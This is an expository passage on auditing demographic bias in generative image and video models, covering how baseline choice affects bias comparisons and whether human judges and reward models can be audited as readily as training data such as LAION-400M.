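A different baseline can reverse which of two models counts as more biased. Under the midpoint rule, this happens when the two baselines lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between the models' results. Tuning with the reward model HPSv2.1 cut the share of men in generated videos from 90% to 61%. The midpoint is 75.5%, so this was an improvement for anyone who thinks the share should be lower than that. Tuning with HPSv2.0 raised the share from 90% to 96%, which is an improvement only for someone whose target is above 93%. People who disagree about the ideal share can therefore agree about both results. When the midpoint falls between plausible baselines, the developer can report the distance from each, preferably having named the main one before running the test.

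### Can you audit a judge?

People who still see a real tension can argue that bias in the data can at least be measured, which is a better argument than the appeal to neutrality. Anyone with access to the pictures can count how many of the cooks are women, publish the number and correct for it. When a volunteer picks one of two pictures, or says which of three faces is the odd one out, only the choice is recorded, and even the volunteer may not know the reason for it. A reward model or an aligned teacher then extends those choices to millions of cases that no person has looked at. On this view, a developer should prefer the bias that can be inspected, even if it is somewhat larger.

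The data are less open than the argument implies. To count the people in LAION-400M, the researchers needed one model to find them, three more to label examples, and classifiers trained on the examples where those models agreed. They could retrieve only about 91% of the original pictures, because LAION distributes web addresses and some images were no longer online. Human judgment also re-entered the process when two people checked the ethnicity labels. Their agreement with each other was 0.654 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the classifier agreed with them about as well (0.638). The gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden, which could build a stereotype into the audit itself. Unlike LAION-400M, the training data for OpenAI's original CLIP are not public, which is why Seshadri and colleagues could not work out how much of Stable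 Diffusion's bias came from the component that reads the prompt.

It also understates what a developer can learn about judges. Guilbeault and colleagues report the gender, age, ethnicity, politics, income and education of the people who labelled their faces, and checked that the results held after allowing for these differences. Andrews and colleagues estimated how much each worker relied on features such as "female". A researcher can also show judges two pictures that differ only in the person's gender and see whether their answers change, an experiment nobody can run on the web. Checking judges is simpler still when the task has known answers, which is how Glickman and Sharot detected a skew of only 3 points.

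Part of the argument still holds. Employment figures can be used to check a count of cooks or engineers, but no official record shows which two faces are most alike or which video is better. Swapping the gender in a picture will show whether judges respond to gender, but someone still has to decide whether they should. If the auditors share the judges' assumptions, they may not think to run the test. Human judgments are also used in addition to the original data, so the developer of an aligned model has two sources of bias to examine.

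That is a reason to record who judged what, to release the judgments and to test the judges with matched pairs. It is a weaker reason to leave human judgments out, because that wouldn't reduce the remaining bias. Training can enlarge a skew from either source, so the developer has to test the trained model in any case.
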